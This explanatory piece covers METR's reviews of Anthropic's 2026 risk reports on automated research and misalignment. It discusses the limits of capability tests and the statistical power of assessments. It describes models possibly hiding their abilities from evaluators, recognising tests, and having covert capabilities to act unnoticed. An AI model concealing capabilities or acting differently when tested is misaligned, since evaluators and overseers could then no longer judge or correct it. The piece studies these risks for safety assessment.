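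Recent models pass most of the easier tests, which leaves only a few very hard tasks on which they might fail. Anthropic didn't run its automated tests of AI research skills on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the highest human scores on many of them. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR concluded that it could not set a bound with these tasks, and it would have needed more hard tasks that were ready to use.

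METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Part of the evidence was qualitative. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focused on the wrong measures of success. These failures support the conclusion but don't provide a numerical bound.

METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. It had ten working days of access to run a few tests of its own. The benchmarks cover far more than METR could have tested in that time, but the scores came from the company whose model it was assessing. In its later evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

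When tests no longer produce failures, developers may turn to their staff's opinions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed, up to 17% of the staff might disagree, and the employees might all share the same blind spots. METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was low, because of evidence that appeared later.

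The next risk report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, 2026. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risk from those models was low, but they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had extensive access to non-public data. A model can thus have crossed a warning threshold that its developer thinks it hasn't reached, even when both the developer and an outside reviewer consider the immediate risk low.

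Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. Its first claim on this subject is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to carry out harmful actions without being noticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

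Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. That is a problem of statistical power. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and an assessment never raises a false alarm but detects a dangerous model only half the time. A reassuring result then lowers the probability of danger only to about 5%. If the assessment detected 95% of dangerous models, the same result would lower it to about 0.6%. Repeating the assessment helps only if the result might change. An assessment that misses a danger because the model hides its abilities or the tests don't cover them will probably miss it again.

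In the risk report, Anthropic acknowledges as limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognize tests more often than it believes. An argument from limited capability must also be rechecked for every new model. By September, Anthropic reported somewhat stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.1 than in its earlier models, although it still assessed the risk as low.
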